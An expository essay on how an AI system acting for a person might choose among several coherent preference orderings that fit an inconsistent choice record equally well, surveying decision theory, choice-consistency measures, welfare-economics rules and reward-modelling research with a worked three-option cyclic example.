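# Choosing among equally faithful coherent versions of an inconsistent preference

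## How one inconsistent record can fit several consistent preferences

A person's choices and judgements often contradict one another. Someone may choose one holiday plan over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. No consistent ranking of the plans matches all three choices, but several come equally close. An AI system acting for this person still has to decide what to do. It can adopt one of the rankings, combine them, guard against the worst result under any of them, or ask the person. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have developed versions of each approach, but they disagree about which is best and whether any of the rankings is right.

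The system works out what a person prefers from a record of their observed choices or judgements. A record may hold three answers to direct questions or years of purchases. The terms for saying when the preferences behind a record are consistent come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

### Orderings and utilities

A preference ordering ranks options from most to least wanted, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. An ordering is coherent if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if it compares every pair of options, so that the traveller either ranks one city above the other or holds them equal. It is transitive if its comparisons chain together, so that a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above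 Amsterdam also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam.

Both conditions have critics. Completeness is easy to accept when the options are investment portfolios, but harder when someone has to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector whose preferences among three stamps run in a circle. If she will pay ten cents for every swap to a stamp she likes better, a dealer can return her to her original stamp in three swaps, leaving her thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that each swap remains worth some payment to her, whatever she has already paid, so a collector who stops paying after the first round avoids further losses.

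A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. For the traveller's ordering, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 2 and 1, because only their order matters. Such numbers can't be used to compare risky options, because changing them can change which option has the higher average even when their order stays the same. For example, 2 and 4 have a higher average than 0 and 5, but a lower average than 0 and 10.

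Preferences over gambles supply the missing information. Suppose the traveller finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. That figure is the gamble's expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 exactly when a person's preferences over gambles fit this pattern. The preferences have to be complete and transitive, and they have to meet two further conditions:

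- Continuity: for any worst, middle and best outcome, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

When gambles matter, a coherent preference must also be representable by expected utility. The zero and unit of these utilities are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale.

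### Gaps and contradictions

A record can fall short of coherence because it leaves comparisons out. Suppose it shows only that a person picked A over B, and C never came up. C could go above both, between them or below both, and all three orderings agree with the record. Completion means filling such gaps so that the result is coherent, which requires satisfying transitivity and every other requirement of rationality. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that incomplete preferences can be completed in this way.

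Gaps have different causes. A person who has never thought about a comparison may have a settled preference that a little reflection would reveal. In other cases she could reach any of several answers, and nothing yet determines which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences also allows for comparisons that nobody can resolve, and suggests as an example the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic account of expected utility without completeness, found the completeness axiom, unlike the others, "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021), which quotes him, studies the usual way of representing incomplete preferences. This uses a set of utility functions, and ranks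 one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set does.

A record can also contain answers that clash, most simply when the same person answers the same question differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of AI-written responses, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found the milder judgements so unstable that they tested their models only on pairs where the person had called one response much better. If a record has A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday, either ordering of A and B contradicts one answer. Repairing the record means reversing or dropping answers until the rest are coherent, and there is usually more than one way to do it.

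Choices can conflict even when no question is repeated and the preferences don't form a circle. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Each choice looks sensible, but no utility function yields both, because the second pair of options is just the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each. Reversing either choice would repair the inconsistency.

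A candidate is a coherent preference ordering or utility function that fits the record as well as any other does. Fit depends on how we measure an ordering's departure from the record, and the simplest measure counts the answers that the ordering reverses. Candidates that come from completion reverse no answers, but each candidate that comes from repair reverses at least one, so the person could object to it by pointing to her own answer.

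There is no sharp border between contradictory and underdefined values. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, calls values contradictory when firm opinions conflict, as when someone enjoys food and also wants to be thin. He calls them underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and the answer changes with the wording of the question. He notes that underdefined values become contradictory as the opinions get firmer. An observer can therefore treat a hesitant answer as a gap or as one side of a contradiction, depending on how seriously they take it.

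### Three options in a circle

The smallest record with a cycle has three answers, in which a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone can answer this way without being very confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other two colours.

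Three options have six orderings without ties. Written from best to worst, they compare with the record as follows.

| Ordering | A over B | B over C | C over A | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | agrees | agrees | contradicts | 1 |
| BCA | contradicts | agrees | agrees | 1 |
| CAB | agrees | contradicts | agrees | 1 |
| ACB | agrees | contradicts | contradicts | 2 |
| BAC | contradicts | agrees | contradicts | 2 |
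| CBA | contradicts | contradicts | agrees | 2 |

The candidates are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each comes from dropping a different one of the three answers. Without "C over A", for instance, the other two answers give ABC. Each candidate therefore reverses one answer. Orderings with ties do worse if a tie counts as half a reversal wherever the person made a definite choice. Every such ordering then scores 1.5 reversals, including the one that ranks all three options equal.

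With one definite answer per pair, a circle is the only way a record over three options can be inconsistent. Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight records. Six are coherent, and the other two are circles, one in each direction, with three candidates each. Richer records can break the tie between candidates. Suppose the person answers each question ten times, and picks A over B nine times, B over C nine times, and C over A only six times. ABC then contradicts eight of the thirty answers, while BCA and CAB contradict fourteen each.

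Real decisions usually include a way to leave things as they are, so the example needs a fourth option, a default D. It also needs numbers for comparing procedures that use more than rankings.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (ABC) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| u2 (BCA) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| u3 (CAB) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Under u1, B is as good as a coin toss between A and C, and D is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. The other two candidates follow the same pattern with A, B and C in different positions. D ranks third of the four options under every candidate.

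These numbers are an added assumption. The record contains only three choices, none of them between gambles, so a utility of 0.9 for the middle option would fit it as well as 0.5. None of the choices includes D either, so D could take any of four places in each of the three orderings. That gives twelve orderings of the four options, each reversing one recorded choice. The example therefore involves both repair and completion. Repair leaves three possible orderings of the other options, and we then stipulate where D goes. The common scale from 0 to 1 is a further assumption, which matters when anyone compares or adds utilities across candidates.

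### Why an even-handed rule cannot single out A, B or C

A rule that ignores the names of the options cannot select the ordering ABC from the circular record. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the answer "A over B" becomes "B over C", "B over C" becomes "C over A", and "C over A" becomes "A over B". The record as a whole is unchanged, so the rule must still select ABC. But the renaming turns the ordering ABC into BCA, so a rule that ignores names would have to select BCA instead, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes BCA and CAB.

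Renaming turns u1 into u2, u2 into u3 and u3 into u1, and leaves D where it was. So even a rule that takes the three utility functions cannot choose A alone if it treats all candidates alike and all options alike, because by the same reasoning it would also have to choose B and C.

Voting theorists know this as a conflict between three properties defined in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021). A voting rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, neutral if it treats all options alike, and resolute if it always produces a single winner. With two voters and two options, no rule has all three properties. If one voter ranks a above b and the other ranks b above a, swapping the options and then the voters restores the original rankings, so an anonymous and neutral rule cannot choose either option alone. A person who gives opposite answers on Monday and Thursday presents the same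 problem, with days in place of voters.

An even-handed rule can still declare A, B and C tied, or pick one of them by fair lottery. It can also choose D, whose place in the example differs from theirs. A rule that selects A outright has to use something else. It might use a fact about the person that the record leaves out, such as which answer she gave with the least hesitation, or a convention such as alphabetical order, which gives her no reason to accept the result.

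### How an AI system comes to face the choice

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, the developers fit a reward model that gives every response a number, and they then train the system to produce responses with high numbers. Some model of human choice has to connect the comparisons to the numbers. The most common one, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, treats people as noisily rational. The probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c), where β runs from zero, for random choice, up towards infinity, for a person who always takes the best option. For a choice between two responses X and Y with rewards r(X) and r(Y), and with β set to 1, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

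P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(Y) − r(X)))

Assigning each response a single number forces the modelled preferences to be transitive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that such a model cannot represent a pattern in which people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each with probability above one half. In the Bradley–Terry model, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, so no choice of rewards can make all three answers in the circular record more likely than not. The best fit gives A, B and C equal rewards and predicts every answer with probability one half. Something other than the person's choices then determines which of the three the trained system favours.

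Newer models keep the circle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) split preferences into a transitive part, which gives each response an ordinary score, and a separate cyclic part. If the three preferences in the example are equally strong, each option wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin, so all three get the same score and the cyclic part accounts for all the preferences. Such a model can reproduce the record but can't rank the options. Huang and colleagues instead train the system towards a Nash equilibrium, here a way of responding that no alternative beats on average. With equally strong preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each option a third of the time, which is the fair lottery again.

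It would help to know why the answers clash. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, note that experiments regularly find violations of transitivity, and that these pose little problem if they are only noise around a transitive preference. They would matter much more if the preferences themselves were nontransitive. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) shows that, under mild conditions, transitive preferences that vary at random can produce the same choices as fixed nontransitive ones, so telling the two explanations apart takes data beyond the choices themselves.

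Language models can also make circular judgements. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions and found rates of circular judgements from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such circles as a mixture of several transitive orderings. If human circles arose in the same way, ABC, BCA and CAB might all describe the person some of the time. At most one of the three would describe her if the circles were noise, and the record would contain too little information to show which.

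Even counting reversals assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that, without this assumption, we cannot rule out from behaviour that a person systematically chooses what she likes least, even if we favour simpler explanations. Any list of candidate preferences therefore depends on some prior view of how people err.

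On some views, a system that has to act need not choose among its three candidates. It can rely on the comparisons that come out the same under all of them and treat the rest as open. Other views combine the candidates by a voting rule or by a weighted sum of their utilities. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which ethical theory is correct, have developed Borda rules, which give each option points for its rank under every candidate. More cautious rules guard against the worst candidate. Maximin chooses the option whose lowest value under any candidate is highest, and minimax regret chooses the option whose largest shortfall from a candidate's best option is smallest. The system can also defer to the person, letting her make the decision or select a candidate.

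## Views on which no choice among the candidates is needed

A tie among three candidates is a problem only if the tie is genuine, the system has to act where the candidates disagree, and it matters which one it follows. Some economists dispute that the tie is genuine and refine the measure of fit until one ordering fits best. Others accept the tie and would have the system act only on comparisons that nothing in the record contradicts. Stuart Armstrong hopes that the choice doesn't matter because any carefully built utility function would serve the person well enough.

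### Breaking the tie with a finer measure

Suppose an ordering ranks ten dishes, and the person picks one from a menu of all ten. Picking the tenth-ranked dish departs further from the ordering than picking the second, but a plain count of contradicted choices treats the two alike. Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, separate them with a measure they call the swaps index. If the person chooses a from a menu M, the choice costs one swap for every option in M that the ordering places above a. The tenth dish costs nine swaps and the second costs one. The index weights each choice by its share of the record, f(M, a), and looks for the ordering P with the lowest total:

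swaps index = min over P of Σ f(M, a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a)

The ordering that reaches the minimum serves as a ranking of what is good for the person, and the minimum measures how inconsistent her choices were.

When every menu is a pair, each contradicted choice counts as one swap, so the index is the number of reversals. ABC, BCA and CAB still tie on the circular record, but Apesteguia and Ballester point out that almost every record has a unique best ordering. To see why in the circular case, let p, q and r be the shares of the answers "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". ABC reverses only the last and scores r, while BCA scores p and CAB scores q. Two orderings can tie for first place only if their scores are exactly equal, and the smallest change in either score breaks the tie. A choice from a larger menu can also break it. If the person also picks A when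 all three options are available, ABC requires one swap in total and every other ordering requires at least two.

A theorem also supports the index. Suppose the person has a true utility for each option, and a random error shifts each utility whenever she chooses. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution for every option. In any menu, she then chooses better options at least as often as worse ones. Moving a worse option above a better one therefore adds at least as many swaps as it removes, so the true ordering has the lowest total. If every menu occurs in the record, no other ordering has a total that low. Apesteguia and Ballester prove a similar result for the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, provided that better options are the starting point at least as often as worse ones.

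The theorem concerns long-run frequencies, so three answers are far too few for it to apply. Under the random errors it assumes, the better of two options wins more than half the time, so the majority answers settle into a coherent ordering as the record grows. If they remain circular, the errors don't have the assumed form, and the theorem gives no reason to trust the winner.

The index can also rank one option above another even if the person never chose the first when both were available. In one record of 100 choices, based on an example in the same paper, the person picks x over y 45 times, y over z 45 times, z over x five times, and y from all three options five times. The ordering xyz requires ten swaps, and every other ordering requires at least 45. So the index ranks x above z, although she never chose x when z was available. Apesteguia and Ballester count it as a merit that the index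 uses the whole record to rank each pair. The person might disagree, since the index goes against all five of her direct choices between x and z.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) object in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* that the index allows neither ties nor gaps. Someone who is indifferent between all the options and picks at random counts as the least rational chooser possible, because no strict ordering fits random choices well. An AI system relying on the index would attribute to this person a full ranking she doesn't have.

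### Rival measures pick different winners

An older measure, which the economists Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985, is the smallest number of choices we would have to discard to make the rest coherent. It can disagree sharply with the swaps index. Suppose a person picks C from A, B and C twice, B over C twice, A over C once and A over B once.

| Ordering | Swaps | Choices to discard |
|---|---|---|
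| ABC | 4 | 2 |
| ACB | 4 | 4 |
| BAC | 5 | 3 |
| BCA | 4 | 4 |
| CAB | 3 | 3 |
| CBA | 4 | 4 |

Each measure has a unique winner, but the swaps index puts C first and the older measure puts it last. They differ in how they treat the two choices from the full menu. Under the ranking ABC, the swaps index counts each of these choices as a serious mistake, worth two swaps, whereas the older measure counts all mistakes equally.

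Kemeny's rule, from voting theory, is closely related to the swaps index. It selects the ordering with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. If we treat each answer about a pair as a vote, the rule minimises reversals and agrees with the swaps index. Finding the ordering is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large record.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, avoid that search with a method now known as HodgeRank. It starts from a number Y(i, j) for how strongly the record favours option i over option j, and a weight w(i, j) for how many comparisons lie behind that number. It then gives each option a score s so as to minimise

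Σ w(i, j) × (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer solves quickly. The part of the data that the scores cannot explain is circular, and Jiang and colleagues use its size to check the ranking. If this part is large, they conclude that the data have no reasonable overall ranking. The circular record is the extreme case, since the scores explain none of it.

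The check measures how much of the record is circular, which a count of reversals does not. In the earlier record of thirty answers, the majorities were nine to one for A over B and for B over C, and six to four for C over A. Kemeny's rule comfortably selects ABC. If Y is the margin of victory as a share of the answers about each pair, so that nine to one gives 0.8, HodgeRank scores A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and −0.2. These scores give the same ordering but explain only 18% of the squared margins, and the other 82% is circular.

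The two methods can also rank options differently when the majorities don't form a circle. Suppose A beats B by six answers to four, A beats C by six to four, and B beats C by ten to none. Kemeny's rule gives ABC, which reverses eight answers, while BAC would reverse ten. Least squares puts B first, because B's one large win outweighs A's two narrow ones.

A finer measure usually removes the tie between candidates, but the designer then has to choose between measures. Apesteguia and Ballester try to settle that choice with seven axioms, and prove that only the swaps index, up to a change of scale, satisfies them all. They also say that the appeal of three of the axioms may depend on having no information beyond the choices. Without those three, a much wider family of indices qualifies, in which the penalty for contradicting a choice can vary with the ordering, the menu and the option. One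 of the three is neutrality, which requires the index to ignore the names of the options, and no neutral measure can separate the candidates in the circular record. If we drop neutrality and give "C over A" the smallest penalty, ABC wins, but only because we chose that penalty.

Moving the problem may still make it easier. The best reason for using a particular measure is an account of how people go wrong, as in the theorem about random errors. The problem then becomes identifying the kinds of mistakes this person makes, and what psychologists know about human error can help with that.

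### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Behaviour alone can't reveal which choices were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which includes all her biases and turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that produces the same behaviour.

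Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour regardless of reward.
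- She wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and fails perfectly.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the wants and the planner. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program.

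If the person with the circular record tends to pick what she likes less, the mirror image of each candidate replaces it. CBA, ACB and BAC, the three orderings ruled out by counting reversals, then each fit her answers with a single lapse from that tendency.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because they have to specify how strong each bias is and in which situations it applies. They leave this second claim as a conjecture, and the mirror image doesn't depend on it.

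Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake and which wants are plausible. No observation can supply these assumptions. They infer that people already share some such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes.

A designer can therefore defend a measure of fit by appealing to an assumption that nearly everyone accepts, such as that people mostly choose what they like better. That assumption is enough to exclude CBA, but choosing between ABC and BCA takes a further assumption about which of the three answers was the mistake, and people may not share one.

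### Acting only on what is beyond dispute

The system could instead leave the disputed comparisons open. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed this approach for economists who evaluate policies. They think a person's choices should guide a policymaker simply because the person made them, and they don't look for a true preference behind them. For them, the difficulty is what to do when the choices conflict.

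Their answer is the unambiguous choice relation, which ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. It counts her choices regardless of conditions such as the order of the options, the presence of a default or the time of the decision. If she picks fruit over cake a day ahead and cake over fruit at the table, the relation ranks neither above the other. An analyst may exclude some choices as irrelevant to her welfare, but must give a reason.

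Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles if the record covers every finite menu. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c and c above a. From a menu of all three, the person could not choose b because a is there, c because b is there, or a because c is there. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three rankings must be false.

They also prove that any more decisive relation overrules the person, meaning that it ranks something she chose from a menu below another option on that menu. The swaps index does this with x and z.

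Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from the more traditional assumption that the person has a true preference and makes mistakes. His rule keeps a comparison only if it chains properly with all the others. Suppose the record favours x over y. The transitive core retains that comparison if, for every option z, two conditions hold:

- If the record favours z over x, it also favours z over y.
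- If the record favours y over z, it also favours x over z.

In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) extend the idea to gambles by also requiring the surviving comparisons to satisfy the independence condition of expected utility theory.

Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested on two datasets whether such cautious rules leave too much undecided to be useful. In the first dataset, 102 students chose between plans for receiving 48 euros in instalments. There were two sets of four plans, and the students chose from every menu of two or more plans within each set. The second dataset covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. Choices formed a circle for 53% of the students and all of the households.

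For the people whose choices formed circles, Bouacida and Martin counted how many options each rule left open in an average menu.

| | Students | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice relation | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |

A figure of 1 would mean that the rule always selected a single option. The students' menus averaged about 2.5 plans, so the rule had less to narrow down than in the households' much larger menus. For each household, Bouacida and Martin considered only grocery bundles that the household had bought at some time and could afford. The grocery record didn't cover every menu, so the unambiguous choice relation was no longer guaranteed to be free of cycles. It contained a cycle for 19% of households, while the transitive core contained none for any household.

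These are good results for a method that assumes so little. Most people's inconsistencies seem to be local, so a system could often act for them without relying on a disputed comparison. But for 9% of the students with circles, choices conflicted so much that the unambiguous choice relation settled at most half of their comparisons. The figures also measure how often a rule gives a definite answer, not whether the person would endorse that answer.

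### What unanimity leaves open in the example

The circular record is one of the hard cases because it contains only choices between pairs, so the unambiguous choice relation reproduces the circle. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same three choices and show that a fourth would help. If the person picks A from the menu of all three, C is no longer chosen over A every time both are available. The preferences for A over B and B over C remain, and A becomes the only option that nothing beats.

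The transitive core of the circular record is empty. The core includes "A over B" only if every option ranked above A in the record is also ranked above B. C is ranked above A but below B, so "A over B" is excluded, and the other two comparisons are excluded for the same reason.

The system could look for agreement among the candidates instead of among the choices. The unanimity relation ranks one option above another only when every candidate does. It often matches the unambiguous choice relation. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the two coincide if the person follows a single utility function under each condition of choice, those functions are the candidates, and every menu occurs under every condition. But the two conflict in the record of 100 choices, where xyz is the only candidate under the swaps index. The unanimity relation therefore ranks x above z, while the unambiguous choice relation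 ranks z above x.

The unanimity relation rules out none of the four options A, B, C and D, because no two of them appear in the same order under every candidate. A is above B in ABC and CAB but below B in BCA. The order of B and C also varies, as does the order of C and A. D is below A under two candidates and above A under the third, and the same is true of D relative to B and to C.

The unanimity relation also doesn't favour the cautious response of doing nothing, which here means choosing D. Suppose the system can hold a fair lottery between A, B and C. Under every candidate, that lottery has an expected utility of (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5 and D has 0.4, so all three candidates rank the lottery above D. This doesn't require comparing utilities between candidates, since each ranking uses only that candidate's own scale. A system that falls back on the default whenever the candidates disagree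 would choose something that all of them rank below an available alternative.

### Losing out step by step

Gaps in a preference may also make an agent exploitable. Let A⁻ be A with a small fee attached, so that every candidate values it at 0.05 less than A. Suppose the system holds A for the person, and a trader offers B in exchange. The candidates disagree about A and B, so the system may accept. The trader then offers A⁻ for B, and the system may accept again because the candidates disagree about those too. The person now has A⁻ instead of A, and is worse off under all three candidates.

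The stamp collector in the earlier money pump wanted each swap she paid for. Here the system's preferences only permit the swaps, so it can refuse them without acting against any preference. It can also prevent the loss by adopting a rule never to accept an option that ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would then refuse A⁻.

This rule never requires an agent with transitive preferences and foresight to choose against its own preferences. Suppose an agent has turned down a and must now choose between b and c, where c ranks below b. The rule forbids b because b ranks below a, which leaves c, the worse of the two. But if the agent's preferences are transitive, c also ranks below a. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse than a, and would have kept a.

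The unanimity relation qualifies because every candidate is transitive, so their agreement is too. The transitive core also qualifies. The unambiguous choice relation doesn't always qualify. It may rank a above b and b above c but leave a and c unranked, as happens when the person picks a from all three options. The rule then forbids b but allows c, and the system has to take an option that it ranks below the one it refuses. This defence therefore works better for agreement between candidates than for agreement between choices.

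The rule's drawback is that it makes the system's decision depend on its history. Two systems that hold B may respond differently to the same offer of A⁻, because only one of them once had A. This seems a small burden for a system that keeps records.

*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay co-written by someone who had earlier defended incomplete preferences, raises a different objection, that an agent with such preferences passes up gains. For example, two people share a pizza, and each can veto a swap for another topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The first ranks anchovy last and the second ranks it first, so the first vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and the second vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

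Before any offers arrive, the two people could sign a contract that uses a random draw. The first person would give up the veto on anchovy with one probability, and the second would give up the veto on pepperoni with another. If they set the two probabilities correctly, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, but they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both of them want. According to the essay, a similar gain is available whenever an agent ranks one option above another and leaves a third unranked against both. The agent then has a reason to commit to a complete preference, chosen partly at random.

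The essay only sketches this argument and lists several weak points. The two people may not find probabilities that suit both unless they have the same expectations about which swaps will come up. They also have to be far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade. If the essay is right despite these gaps, acting only on unanimous comparisons isn't a stable policy for a system that can plan ahead. Such a system would do better, by its own standards, to settle the open comparisons in advance. Unanimity would still be a reasonable minimum requirement, since no candidate supports choosing an option that all of them rank below another.

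### Any adequate candidate will do

Armstrong accepts that the system needs a complete utility function, and proposes to build one. He describes this as constructing the function rather than discovering it, because he doesn't assume that a uniquely right one exists. The procedure starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her own thinking between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The system would draw these out with short hypothetical questions that don't lead her towards an answer.

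In outline, the procedure then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. It weights each group by how strongly she feels, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights. To avoid loops, each of these higher preferences may refer only to preferences below it.

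Armstrong also replies this way to the theorem he proved with Mindermann. The theorem concerns behaviour, whereas partial preferences are part of the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong acknowledges that counting them as her real preferences is a normative assumption.

A designer could vary many of the steps, for example by grouping the preferences differently, choosing another common scale or giving less weight to judgements about extreme situations. Each variation would produce a somewhat different utility function. Armstrong hopes that these differences matter little and that every reasonable version would avoid disasters.

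He has two main reasons for this hope. The first is that a person's partial preferences include broad ones, such as not wanting everyone to die. These have great weight in the sum and pull the result away from catastrophe even if some narrower preference has been badly extended. The second is that preferences seldom conflict completely. Someone who craves danger but also wants to be safe can take up a risky-looking sport with good equipment, and a weighted sum tends to produce such compromises.

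Extending preferences to unfamiliar situations is the most doubtful step. Someone may value happy conscious experiences but have no idea how to tell which physical systems are conscious. Two versions of the procedure could agree about humans and dogs but disagree about whether a vast number of computer programs can be happy. Armstrong would give such extreme cases less weight, but how much less is another arbitrary choice.

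To refute his hope, a critic would need two versions of the procedure that both meet his requirements, differ only in an arbitrary step, and lead to very different results. It isn't enough for the utility functions to look different, since functions with different numbers can recommend the same option. What counts is how badly one function's recommendation does by the standards of another. If a(i) is the best option under candidate i, the relevant quantity is

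largest loss = max over i and j of [max over x of u_j(x) − u_j(a(i))]

Armstrong hopes that this number stays small compared with the gap between a good outcome and a disaster. Researchers could test this by running the procedure in simulated environments, changing one arbitrary step at a time, and measuring the loss. A fair test would include unusual options that a capable system might create, because candidates that agree about ordinary life may disagree most about those.

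Bouacida and Martin offer some indirect support, remarking that orderings that tie under the swaps index are likely to be close to one another and to agree near the top. The circular record is an exception, because its three candidates each have a different best option. The largest loss is 1, the whole distance from best to worst. If a system adopts u1 and chooses A, it gives the person the option that u2 ranks last.

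How much that matters depends on what else could happen. Suppose there were a fifth option, E, which every candidate values at −100. All three candidates would avoid E, and the differences between A, B and C would seem minor by comparison. Armstrong's hope would then be correct, and any candidate would keep the person safe. She would still have reason to care which of A, B and C she got, but the hope doesn't help the system choose among them.

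## Letting the candidates vote or adding up their utilities

If it matters which of A, B and C the person gets, the system can give all three candidates some influence over the decision. It could hold a vote among them, or add up their utilities and choose the option with the highest total. Economists developed both methods for groups of people, and some of them think an inconsistent person works much like a group.

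### One person as several voters

In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement* (2007), Green and Hojman explain inconsistent choices as compromises between conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. In an example from their *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (2015), a person divides a dollar with someone else and can keep the whole dollar, 75 cents or 50 cents. She keeps the larger amount when only two of these options are available, but keeps 75 cents when all three are.

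No single ordering produces these choices, but a selfish preference and a generous one can produce them together. The selfish preference ranks the divisions by how much she keeps, and the generous one ranks them in reverse. Suppose the selfish preference has 55% of the weight and the generous one 45%. The selfish preference then decides every choice between two divisions. When there are three, suppose first place counts for 1, second for 0.6 and third for 0. Keeping 75 cents scores 0.6 because both preferences rank it second, while keeping the whole dollar scores 0.55 and the even split scores 0.45.

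An economist sees only a person's choices, which many different sets of preferences could explain. Green and Hojman therefore work out every set that explains the choices, and use them all to calculate bounds on how much a change would help or harm the person.

The circular record shows how wide such bounds can be. Suppose the person's preferences settle each pair by majority. Then more than half of the weight must favour A over B, more than half B over C, and more than half C over A. A coherent ordering can agree with at most two of these answers, so the three shares add up to at most 2. The last two shares together exceed 1, so the share favouring A over B can be anything between one half and 1. Swapping A for B would go against most of her preferences and satisfy some of them, but we can't tell from the record how many.

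In *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, Baldiga and Green (2010) suggest choosing the explanation with the least internal conflict. They measure conflict by the chance that two preferences, drawn at random from the mixture, would pick different options from a random menu. For circular choices, they compare two explanations. The first gives equal weight to the three candidates, ABC, BCA and CAB. The second gives half the weight to ABC and half to its reverse, CBA, so every comparison is a tie that could go either way. If all menus are pairs, the chance of disagreement is 4/9 for the first explanation and 1/2 for the second. But if more than a quarter of menus contain all three options, the second has less conflict. So which explanation of the person's past choices has the least conflict depends on the menus we expect her to face.

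Green and Hojman judge welfare by unanimity among the person's preferences. Bernheim and Rangel object that someone who always picks A over B might have a minority preference for B that always loses the vote. Unanimity then leaves A and B unranked, although her choices never conflict. Baldiga and Green's rule avoids this result because it picks the explanation with the least conflict, which for consistent choices is a single preference.

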